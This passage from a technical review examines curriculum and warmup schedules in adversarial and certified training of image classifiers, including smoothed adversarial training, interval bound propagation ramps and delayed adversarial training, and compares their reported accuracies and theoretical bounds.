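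Liu and colleagues proved that zero weights become optimal for any linear classifier once the adversarial budget is large enough. Their theorem does not cover deep networks, but deep networks usually start training with weights close to zero. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, larger budgets led to smaller gradients, and the weights left their starting region more slowly.

Deep networks can also fail because of dead units. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, outputs zero when its input is negative, and is dead if it does this for every training image. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units because no perturbation changes their output. If a whole layer dies, the later layers receive the same input for every image and the earlier layers receive no gradient. This usually happens in narrow networks with large perturbation budgets, which may be why the small networks of Mądry and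 colleagues put every image in the same class. Liu and colleagues also report that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one. Small networks can therefore represent robust solutions that training at a constant budget fails to find, and a gentler start might help find them.

The kink matters even when training does not collapse. As θ passes through zero, the worst input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the gradient jumps with it. Liu and colleagues derived a general limit on such jumps:

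‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx

The left side is the difference between the gradients at two settings of the weights. L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient can change with the weights and the input, respectively. As the two settings approach each other, L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ shrinks to zero but 2εL_θx does not. A tiny weight update can therefore change the gradient abruptly, and the possible change grows with the budget ε.

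Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by computing the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvalues give the curvature in the directions where the loss curves most, and they increased with the budget. Moving the weights in the most curved direction changed the adversarial perturbations dramatically, while moving them in a random direction hardly changed the perturbations.

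### Stopping an attack at a set difficulty

Sitawarin and colleagues first called their method adversarial training with early stopping, meaning that the attack stops early rather than the training. A 2021 revision renamed it smoothed adversarial training (SAT) and described two versions with different difficulty measures.

P-SAT uses the probability gap, which is the probability margin from the previous section with its sign reversed. The gap runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the network makes an error. PGD continues only while the gap is no greater than a limit λ. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat goes as follows:

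| PGD steps taken | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The attack stops after one step when λ = 0, after two when λ = 1/3, and after three when λ = 2/3. When λ = 1, it never stops early. At λ = 0 the rule closely resembles friendly adversarial training, but P-SAT raises λ to 1, so training ends with full-strength attacks on every image. On the smaller of two CIFAR networks, λ rose in steps at epochs 40, 60 and 80 of 100. A linear alternative raised it from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70.

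With two classes, the rule is the same as capping the loss at −log((1 − λ)/2). The cap is 0.69 at λ = 0, 1.10 at 1/3 and 1.79 at 2/3, and it disappears at λ = 1. Sitawarin and colleagues proved that stopping PGD at the cap solves the capped problem for two classes. For more classes, they use the rule as an approximation.

H-SAT uses curvature itself as the difficulty measure. At each PGD step, it perturbs only a share λ of the images in the batch, choosing those with the smallest Hessian eigenvalues. In the linear schedule, this share rises from 80% to 100% by epoch 30. Calculating exact curvature for every image at every step would take too long, so H-SAT estimates it. The estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.61 to 0.65 with the exact values. Even with these estimates, H-SAT took about 50% longer than plain adversarial training, while P-SAT was slightly faster.

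Although SAT keeps the budget fixed, its perturbations grow during training because a higher λ lets each attack go further and it takes a larger change to fool a more robust network. Attack strength and typical perturbation size therefore increase together, which makes it hard to tell which is responsible for any benefit.

### Results at ordinary and large budgets

Sitawarin and colleagues tested SAT with AutoAttack and kept the best weights from each run, so robust overfitting should not distort the comparison. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

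| Dataset, network and budget | Plain | H-SAT | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, 8/255 | 80.67% / 45.19% | 81.85% / 44.88% | 83.99% / 44.54% |
| CIFAR-10, large, 8/255 | 86.18% / 49.72% | 85.56% / 47.25% | 86.84% / 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, small, 8/255 | 51.76% / 21.93% | 56.64% / 22.25% | 57.90% / 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, large, 8/255 | 60.77% / 24.54% | 61.33% / 25.43% | 62.95% / 24.56% |
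| CIFAR-10, small, 16/255 | 63.66% / 23.78% | 64.27% / 23.19% | 66.99% / 22.42% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 24/255 | 41.68% / 15.21% | 49.85% / 13.35% | 52.58% / 12.24% |
| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.10% / 28.00% | 69.10% / 35.45% | 72.20% / 31.25% |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.55% / 21.05% | 47.50% / 27.75% | 62.15% / 20.00% |

P-SAT had higher clean accuracy than plain training in every row, by as much as 23 points. Its effect on robust accuracy at 8/255 was small, ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.0.

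Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the budget, because attacks at small budgets rarely reach the limit, so SAT differs little from plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, only the benefit to clean accuracy grows this way. P-SAT's deficit in robust accuracy on the small network grew from 0.7 points at 8/255 to 1.4 at 16/255 and 3.0 at 24/255. They judge the methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which can hide such a loss. At 24/255, TRADES and P-SAT had similar sums (64.57 and 64.82), although the robust accuracy of TRADES was 5.74%, less than half that of P-SAT.

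The Imagenette results are better evidence for SAT. H-SAT improved robust accuracy by about seven points at both budgets and clean accuracy as well.

The largest difference was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain adversarial training produced a network that gave the same output for every image, so its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.22%. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random seeds, but none made plain training work at budgets of 0.35 or more. At 0.45, P-SAT reached 58.50% robust accuracy and H-SAT 54.10%. Dynamic adversarial training, which has no explicit smoothing, did best with 65.71%.

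These results suggest that weak early attacks can help a network stop giving the same answer for every input. However, Liu and colleagues trained a different MNIST network at a constant budget of 0.4 without this collapse, and measured about 80% robust accuracy under Square Attack. Mixing weak and strong attacks in random order might also have prevented the collapse, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not report such a control.

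They left CAT out of their comparison, partly because its rounding makes evaluation harder. They also reported that CAT suffers from gradient masking. They gave no figures, but their finding adds to the doubts about CAT's 23-point gain.

### Does a smoother loss explain robustness?

Sitawarin and colleagues tracked three measures of smoothness during training on CIFAR-10: the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the sum of all the eigenvalues and the size of the gradient. All three varied erratically until epoch 40, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth. After that, plain training was the least smooth on every measure. P-SAT had the lowest curvature, and H-SAT had the smallest gradients.

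Once λ reaches 1, SAT and plain training minimize the same loss at the same budget, and Liu and colleagues' limit on gradient jumps is the same for both, so any lasting difference in smoothness must come from where the weights have settled. A related experiment in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a gradual start can have a lasting effect. The experiment perturbed the weights of a CIFAR-100 network rather than its inputs, using perturbations that were either full-sized throughout or gradually increased. Gradually increasing them led to a lower training loss under full-sized perturbations, even after the increase had ended. But a lower training loss under weight perturbations is not the same as robustness to altered test images.

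The link between smoothness and robustness is much weaker in the SAT experiments. The learning rates show that smoothness was measured on the small network, for which robust accuracy was 45.19% with plain training, 44.88% with H-SAT and 44.54% with P-SAT. The smoother networks were less robust. These differences could be chance, but they don't support the idea that lower curvature made the network more robust.

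Sitawarin and colleagues also measured the generalization gap, the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images. It was 2.42 points for plain training, 2.08 for H-SAT and 2.33 for P-SAT, with uncertainties of about 0.2. They described this order as consistent with the curvature measurements, but P-SAT had the lowest curvature and H-SAT the smallest gap. The difference between P-SAT and plain training was also smaller than the uncertainty. A network can also have a small gap simply because it does badly on the training images.

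*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a more consistent connection. Across several learning-rate schedules, the loss surface became sharper immediately after the generalization gap widened. This is a correlation, and the timing suggests that sharpness may result from overfitting. The paper's method, which is meant to flatten the loss surface, provides better evidence that smoothness can help. It narrowly beat TRADES under AutoAttack in Sarkar and colleagues' comparison.

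Curvature is also a flawed measure. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 can change the curvature considerably without changing the network's outputs. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to argue that sharp solutions can generalise as well as flat ones. Easier optimisation could still improve robustness without lowering the final curvature. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022), Wu, Gao and colleagues look for ways to make adversarial training easier to optimise.

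### Adversarial examples as a changing distribution

Shi and Liu start from the fact that the adversarial examples change with every weight update, so each round draws its training data from a new distribution. They measure how far these distributions move using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the examples in one set must be moved to turn it into the other.

Their analysis makes four main assumptions:

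- A small change to the input can change the network's output only by a limited amount, set by a constant R.
- The loss has an upper limit and a similar constant ρ.
- The attack finds the worst perturbation.
- Each update does not increase the error on the examples it uses.

For a fully connected network, they then show that, with high probability,

E(h_T) ≤ (1/T) Σ E_t + O((1/T) Σ t·Δ_t) + C

E(h_T) is the adversarial error on new data after T rounds. E_t is the error that remains after the network has trained on round t's adversarial examples. Δ_t is the Wasserstein distance between the adversarial examples of rounds t − 1 and t. O(...) omits a constant factor. C depends on the network and shrinks roughly as 1/√(nT), where n is the number of training images.

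The final error cannot be much larger than the average training error plus a weighted total of the shifts between rounds. Later shifts have more weight because they separate more of the earlier rounds from the final one. For example, the shift from round 8 to round 9 separates nine rounds (0 to 8) from the final one, so its weight is 9.

The term C shrinks with each extra pass through the same images, as if each round's examples were new data. Robust overfitting is a reason to be cautious about treating them that way.

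To explain curricula, Shi and Liu concentrate on the weighted total of the shifts, J = (1/T) Σ t·Δ_t. They assume that perturbations reach the edge of the budget δ_t and write each shift as

Δ_t = δ_t + k_(t−1)·δ_(t−1)

k lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the adversarial examples change a lot from round to round. If the perturbations keep the same direction and the budget does not fall, k is −1 and the shift is the increase in the budget. If they reverse direction, k is 1 and the shift is the sum of the two budgets.

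Each budget therefore affects J twice, through the shift into its round and the shift out of it. Together, these give δ_t a coefficient of t + (t + 1)k_t in J. A smaller budget reduces J when this coefficient is positive, and a larger budget reduces it when the coefficient is negative. Shi and Liu argue for starting with small perturbations and increasing them later because they expect k to be high early in training, when the network is changing quickly, and low near the end.

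### Can the bound rank schedules?

A small example shows how much the results depend on k. Suppose training lasts four rounds and the test budget is 8. The table gives J for three schedules, first when perturbations keep their direction and then when they reverse every round.

| Budgets in training, then at test | J, same direction | J, reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, then 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, then 8 | 5 | 25 |
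| 0, 0, 0, 0, then 8 | 8 | 8 |

The gradual schedule has a lower J than the constant one only when the perturbations are unstable. In that case, training entirely on clean images has an even lower J and probably a lower average training error, but it leaves the network with almost no robustness. This is consistent with the theorem because the constant factor in front of J grows with R, the network's sensitivity to its input, and training on clean images can leave R very high. Because a schedule can also change the bound through R, J alone cannot rank schedules.

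The argument for larger perturbations late in training also applies only in a narrow range of cases. A larger budget reduces J only when k_t is below −t/(t + 1), which is −0.5 in round 1, −0.9 in round 9 and −0.99 in round 99. Late in training, even a slight change in the perturbations from round to round makes a smaller budget look better.

The bound can also be very loose. If training at a constant budget lasts 120 rounds and each shift is a tenth of the budget, J is about six times the budget. For clean training, J equals the budget.

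Shi and Liu tested their theory by comparing plain and friendly adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with a small and a large network. They trained for 120 epochs with attacks of up to 20 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Friendly training kept its adversarial examples closer to the clean images in the early epochs. k fell gradually in most runs, and J was lower for friendly training in all four comparisons.

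These measurements fit the theory, but a method that uses smaller perturbations should have a lower J whether or not it makes the network more robust. The main text reports J as a share of the largest value in each comparison and gives no robust accuracies for the networks. In the earlier comparison of best weights, friendly training was less robust than plain training, even though friendly training would be expected to have the lower J.

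Shi and Liu also treat CAT's growing number of attack steps as a way of controlling perturbation size. But CAT's perturbations do not grow steadily after the first lesson, so k in their formula can explain CAT only through the stability of the perturbations.

### A simplified bound that fails on a curriculum

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of the bound to argue for a period of standard training before adversarial training:

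R_adv(h_T) ≤ (1/T) Σ R̂_t(h_t) + (L/T) Σ W₁(D_t, D_(t+1)) + sampling error

R_adv(h_T) is the final adversarial risk (the expected loss under attack), and R̂_t is the average loss measured in round t. D_t is the distribution of examples in that round, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the input. Wang and colleagues cite Shi and Liu for this result but omit the weight t on each shift.

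Their derivation assumes that the risk in the final round is at most the average risk over all rounds. This is reasonable if the task stays the same and the network improves, but it fails when the last round is the hardest, as in a curriculum. For example, if the risks in three successive rounds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, half the final risk.

The shift term does not correct the error. If the risk rises only because the examples change, the two shifts add 0.1 and 0.4 to it. The simplified bound adds a third of their total, or 0.17, to the average, giving 0.47, which is still below the true 0.6. With weights of 1 and 2, as in Shi and Liu's reasoning, the added term is (0.1 + 2 × 0.4)/3 = 0.3, and the bound is exactly 0.6.

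The error is greatest for a schedule with a long period of standard training. If a network has a risk of 0 in 99 rounds on clean images and a risk of 1 in one round of full-strength attacks, the average risk is 0.01, and the simplified bound counts only a hundredth of the shift from clean to adversarial examples. For any fixed L, adding more clean rounds could make the bound arbitrarily low, apart from sampling error, while the network remained defenceless against the attacks.

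Wang and colleagues also suggest that standard training reduces the distance between clean and adversarial images in the network's internal features, which would make the later shift less severe. This idea does not depend on the faulty step, but they present it as a hypothesis. Their experiments compare accuracy and training time and do not measure that distance.

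## Increasing the perturbation size when training from scratch

Unlike adding attack steps, increasing the perturbation budget changes the training problem, because the network must give the right answer over a wider range of inputs.

The loss alone may not show whether the perturbation budget or the attacker's strength has changed. The weak attacker on the two-input classifier needed a budget of 0.4 to lower the score from 1.0 to 0.6, because it makes full-sized changes in a poor direction. A perfect attacker can lower the score by the same amount with a budget of 0.133, by making small changes in the best direction.

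The perturbation budget is a more reliable guide to difficulty than the number of PGD steps. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so for fixed weights the worst-case loss never falls as the budget grows, whereas more PGD steps sometimes give a weaker attack. The usual schedule, a ramp, raises the budget from zero to its full size early in training and then holds it there.

### Bounds instead of attacks

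Gradually increasing the perturbation size has mattered most in certified training, which aims for networks whose answers can be proved correct for every perturbation within the budget. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why such proofs are useful. One of the paper's networks still recognised a handwritten 8 after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts, at a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network answer "2".

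Interval bound propagation, or IBP, replaces the attack with arithmetic on ranges. Each pixel value can lie anywhere within ε of its original value, and the method works out, layer by layer, how low and how high each unit's output could go. If a layer has weights W and bias b, and its inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes through the network.

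Take a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose score is their sum minus 0.9. It answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2), the ranges are as follows:

| Budget | First unit | Second unit | Score according to IBP | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
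| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

At a perturbation size of 0.05, IBP proves that the answer stays "yes". At 0.1 the answer still stays "yes", but IBP can't prove it, because it adds the minimums of the two units even though no single input produces both. The first unit is lowest when x₂ is low, and the second is lowest when x₂ is high.

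A network with one hidden unit, ReLU(2x₁), and 0.9 subtracted as before gives the same score as the previous network on each input in the table, but its IBP range is exact. Training on IBP bounds can therefore lower the loss either by making the network more robust or by finding weights that make the same robustness easier to prove.

Gowal and colleagues trained on a mixture of two losses:

L = κ · (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

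The worst-case scores are the lower end of the range for the correct class and the upper end for every other class. When the perturbation budget is zero, the two losses are identical and this is standard training.

### Why the bounds explode at random weights

The trouble starts when a network with random weights meets the full budget. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much wider the ranges become from one layer to the next. A unit with n inputs adds up n ranges, each multiplied by the size of a weight, and a ReLU then halves the average width. The growth per layer is therefore

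(n/2) × the average size of a weight

With Xavier initialization, a common way to set the starting weights, each layer widens the range of possible values by a factor of √n/4, where n is the number of inputs per unit. The factor is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per unit and about 45 for one with 32,768. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a pixel's range is about 0.06 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Three layers with a factor of 6 widen it to about 14, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

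With ranges this wide, the worst-case scores depend little on the image, and an easy way to lower the loss is to shrink the ranges by making the network ignore its input. Standard training doesn't have this problem because random positive and negative weights largely cancel when they multiply actual pixel values, but the range widths are computed from |W|, which has no negative entries to cancel the positive ones.

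Certified training with interval bound propagation (IBP) uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which can be far higher than the true value. Gradually increasing the perturbation size limits how loose this bound is early in training, as well as how large the perturbations are. Adversarial training doesn't have a loose upper bound to limit, because PGD computes the loss on a real input, and that loss never exceeds the true worst case. There is therefore less reason to expect the same benefit when an attack supplies the training examples.

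### A ramp that training could not do without

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates, or 3,200 epochs. The perturbation budget stayed at zero for the first 5,000 updates, rose linearly over the next 50,000 (1,600 epochs), then stayed at its maximum, 10% above the 8/255 used for testing. During the ramp, κ fell from 1 to either 0.5 or 0.

Certified accuracy reached 32.04%, meaning that a solver could prove the classification correct for every perturbation within the budget on that share of test images. The best earlier method listed for 8/255 had reached 26.67%, at a slightly smaller budget. Clean accuracy was only 49.49%, and accuracy under PGD with 200 steps was 34.77%. IBP alone certified 31.56% of the images, nearly as many as the much slower solver, so training had found weights for which the simple bounds were almost tight.

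They tested the ramp on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.4. With it, the median certified accuracy over ten runs was 75.06% for a small network and 83.67% for a large one. Without it, no network got beyond 11.35% accuracy, which is what answering "1" for every test image would score. The experiment doesn't establish that the budget has to rise steadily, because it didn't test a mixture of small and large budgets from the start, which might also have kept the networks from giving every image the same answer.

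### Shortening the ramp

If exploding bounds are the reason for the ramp, better starting weights should reduce the need for it. Shi and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, so that the growth factor is exactly 1.

They also addressed dead units, which IBP training favours, especially when the ramp is short, because their output ranges have zero width. They placed batch normalization after every layer to rescale each unit's values to a stable mean and spread. In their 160-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, this reduced the share of dead units from 91% to 76%. They added penalties for wide ranges and for an imbalance between active and dead units, and phased out these penalties as the budget rose.

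They kept a ramp, but a much shorter one. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs of a seven-layer network:

| Changes to IBP training | 70 epochs, 20 of them in the ramp | 160 epochs, 80 of them in the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.82% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalization | 30.12% | 32.99% |
| Batch normalization and new starting weights | 30.40% | 32.37% |
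| Batch normalization and penalties | 30.71% | 33.66% |
| All three | 31.19% | 34.42% |

With all three changes, training for 160 epochs gave a higher certified accuracy than Gowal and colleagues had reached with 3,200. The best single run reached 34.97%, which the paper reports in its abstract, but the average is a fairer measure. Another method, which trained for 2,000 epochs including a 900-epoch warm-up, had reached 33.38% with about 20 times as much computation.

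The starting weights helped less than the theory might suggest. On their own, they slightly lowered accuracy in the longer runs, and they clearly helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues point out that the effect of initialization can fade while the perturbation budget is still small, and that the new weights shrink the network's ordinary outputs, which may slow training in the early epochs.

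In the two columns, the runs with the longer ramp also had more epochs at the full budget, so they can't show how long a ramp should be. The TinyImageNet runs give a cleaner comparison because they all lasted 80 epochs. Doubling the ramp from 10 epochs to 20 changed the certified accuracy from 17.55% to 17.64% on one network, from 17.51% to 17.25% on a second and from 14.23% to 14.22% on a third. Once the ramp was long enough for the network to start learning, lengthening it made little difference. But the budget in these runs was only 1/255, and a larger budget may well need a longer ramp.

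Starting with tighter bounds is another way to reduce the dependence on a ramp. CROWN-IBP uses a slower, tighter calculation at first and shifts to plain IBP as the budget grows. In the 160-epoch runs, a fast version of it reached 30.33%, below the 32.99% for plain IBP with the same batch normalization. Shi and colleagues found that this version needs longer training to do well, so tighter early bounds did not make up for a short schedule.

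### Large budgets in adversarial training

Adversarial training can collapse at a large budget, even though it has no exploding bounds. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains this through the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network gets wrong. It proves that when the budget is no larger than the margin, a training step that lowers the loss at that budget raises a lower bound on the margin. When the budget exceeds the margin, the step raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink.

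Suppose an image has a margin of 2/255 and the loss is positive wherever the network is wrong. Before an update, the worst loss is 0 at a distance of 2/255 and 6 at 8/255. The update lowers the worst loss at 8/255 to 4, but the worst loss now reaches 0 at 1/255, so the margin has halved. This is an improvement under the objective for training at a budget of 8/255, even though the image has become easier to attack. An update that lowered the worst loss at 2/255 would have increased the margin.

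Ding and colleagues concluded that a large budget should start small. Their method, PGD with linear scaling, raises the budget from zero to its full value in equal steps over 50 epochs. They tested each network with PGD from many random starts and with adversarial examples made on all the other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. In the CIFAR-10 results below, each column after the first gives robust accuracy at one test budget:

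| Training method and budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Ramp, 8/255 | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% | 1.48% |
| Constant, 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| Ramp, 16/255 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| Constant, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| Ramp, 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

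Gradually increasing the perturbation size during training made little difference at 8/255 and 16/255. At 24/255, it raised clean accuracy by 47 points, making an otherwise useless network able to classify unperturbed images, and it improved robustness to smaller perturbations. It did not improve robustness at 24/255 itself, where robust accuracy was 9.66% with the gradual increase and 9.69% without it. Both are slightly below the 10% that a network scores on CIFAR-10, at any perturbation size, by giving every image the same answer.

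The collapse was not inevitable either. The CIFAR-10 network that Sitawarin and colleagues trained at a constant 24/255 was more robust at the full budget than the one Ding and colleagues trained with a ramp, though the two groups used different networks and settings. One possible cause of the collapse is the learning rate. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the settings of 21 published methods, and the starting rate it lists for Ding and colleagues, 0.3, is the highest. A lower learning rate might therefore prevent the collapse without a ramp.

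Liu and colleagues' remedy for the slow start at large budgets is consistent with this suspicion. Their periodic adversarial scheduling varies the budget in repeated cycles instead of raising it once. They reported that it outperformed plain adversarial training and was much less sensitive to the learning rate, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for some of the gain.

The margin argument also has a gap early in training, when most margins are close to zero and almost any budget exceeds them. A ramp meets the theorem's condition only if the margins grow at least as fast as the budget, which rises by about half a brightness level per epoch on the way to 24/255. Max-margin adversarial training, the main algorithm of Ding and colleagues, addresses this by giving each image its own budget, equal to its estimated margin. It leaves images that the network misclassifies unchanged.

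With a cap of 32/255 on the individual budgets, that method reached 84.36% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 47.18% at 8/255, 18.91% at 16/255 and only 4.77% at 24/255. Constant training at 8/255 gave nearly the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was almost seven points lower. This comparison does not isolate the effect of pacing, because a third of the method's loss also comes from unaltered images throughout training.

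### No gain on residual networks at 8/255

Most work on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 8/255, and there the best test of a ramp comes from Pang and colleagues. They trained two residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it, for 110 epochs. The budget rose from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. They kept the best weights from each run and used AutoAttack, so neither robust overfitting nor a weak attack should distort the result. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

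| Length of ramp | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10, a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% / 48.51% | 86.07% / 52.19% |
| 10 epochs | 82.64% / 48.44% | 86.66% / 51.88% |
| 15 epochs | 82.75% / 48.17% | 86.43% / 52.06% |
| 20 epochs | 82.78% / 48.48% | 86.73% / 51.70% |

All six ramps raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, each by less than a point. These differences could be chance, and they are much smaller than the effects of other settings. A slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Pang and colleagues also found that only 2 of the 21 methods warmed up the attack at all, and one of those, CAT, keeps the budget fixed.

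In the same experiments, stopping each attack early, as friendly adversarial training does, raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points. Ramping up the perturbation size changed both accuracies much less. The ramp lasted at most 20 epochs, leaving at least 90 at the full perturbation size, whereas early stopping weakens some attacks until training ends.

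### Are vision transformers different?

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) recommends a budget ramp for these networks and reports gains. But the gains are for a whole recipe that also includes lighter data augmentation and larger weight decay. Weight decay made a large difference in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the ramp.

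The effect of ramping up the budget could depend on the architecture. Transformers are often unstable early in training, so developers commonly raise the learning rate gradually, and a small initial budget might help stabilize them too. Pang and colleagues also tried a gradual learning rate on their residual networks, and it was as ineffective as the budget ramp. ResNet-18 scored between 48.12% and 48.37% under AutoAttack with it, and 48.51% without it. Neither method can help much when a network already trains well from the first epoch.

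On this view, the need for a ramp depends on whether the loss at the full budget gives random weights a useful direction. With IBP at a large budget, the loss gives no useful direction, and the ramp was indispensable. In adversarial training at 24/255, the loss sometimes fails in the same way, depending on the network and its settings. On residual networks at 8/255, the loss is useful from the start, and the ramp gained nothing. Transformers could fall in between, but the transformer recipe comes from ImageNet, while the residual network results of Pang and colleagues come from CIFAR-10. ImageNet has larger images and many more classes, either of which could make the start of training harder for any architecture.

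An experiment would separate these explanations if it trained both kinds of network on the same data and at the same perturbation budgets, with and without a ramp, and tuned the learning rate well for each version. All the networks would need to start from random weights, because a pretrained network already has useful features and a ramp may help by protecting them.

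## Standard training first, adversarial training second

A network that starts training on clean images can learn useful features before it trains on adversarial ones. The simplest version begins with standard training, then continues on the same dataset with adversarial training at the full perturbation budget. Researchers have claimed that this reduces computing time and improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Skipping attacks in the first stage is bound to save time, but the effect on accuracy is harder to determine.

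### Delaying the attacks

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) examined whether attacks early in training help in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD(10), then tested the finished network on adversarial examples made against its earlier weights. It classified examples made against the weights from the first epochs almost as well as clean images. They concluded that the early attacks contribute little. However, the finished network may resist these examples partly because it trained on similar ones.

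Their method, delayed adversarial training, begins with clean images and switches once the training loss comes within a set percentage of its recent average. Plain and delayed training both lasted up to 155 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. In the table, each cell gives the plain result, then the delayed one, with robust accuracy under PGD(10) at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Hours | Clean | Robust |
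|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 / 7.8 | 86.8% / 87.9% | 48.5% / 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 / 3.7 | 75.2% / 74.4% | 41.0% / 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 73.8% / 72.8% | 37.0% / 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 / 4.0 | 44.2% / 46.6% | 15.2% / 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 44.7% / 46.7% | 14.2% / 14.2% |

The time savings follow from simple arithmetic. If a share c of the epochs uses clean images, and a clean epoch takes s seconds while an adversarial one takes a seconds, the share of time saved is

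c(1 − s/a)

The saving is therefore always smaller than the share of clean epochs. For the WideResNet, a full run of standard training took 2.2 hours, so s/a is 2.2/14.7, or 0.15. The 47% saving implies that about 55% of the epochs were clean, so the switch came at around epoch 85. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) also reports a large saving from delayed training, and a saving of about 70% from combining delayed training with its own lower-compute method.

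The robustness results are less clear. ResNet-18 gained 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, but when Gupta and colleagues stopped both runs early, the gap shrank to half a point (40.6% against 41.1%). Most of the original gain probably came from robust overfitting in plain training, which had more adversarial epochs. That doesn't explain the WideResNet result, because its gain grew to 4.4 points with early stopping. Gupta and colleagues repeated the WideResNet experiment with other random starting weights and got similar curves, but they tested robustness only with PGD.

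### The learning rate at the switch

Gupta and colleagues found that switching to adversarial training after the first cut in the learning rate reduced both clean and robust accuracy. With smaller updates, the network could no longer adapt well to the attacks.

*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) provides more precise measurements using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a weight update on one image changes the network's output on another. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, then stayed almost constant until the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Different training methods produced nearly the same kernel during this period, which suggested that clean images could replace adversarial ones until epoch 100.

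The researchers tested this using a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. All runs lasted 200 epochs:

| Clean epochs | Time in seconds | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 90 | 12,150 | 81.20% | 49.44% |
| 110 | 10,850 | 81.67% | 49.11% |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.43% | 47.20% |
| 150 | 8,250 | 77.27% | 43.60% |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.27% | 43.22% |

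With robust overfitting largely absent, starting with 90 clean epochs saved a third of the training time but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points. The paper nevertheless says the time saving did not sacrifice performance. The standard deviation for the 90-epoch setting was only 0.08 points, although the paper gives none for the baseline. Clean accuracy did not improve.

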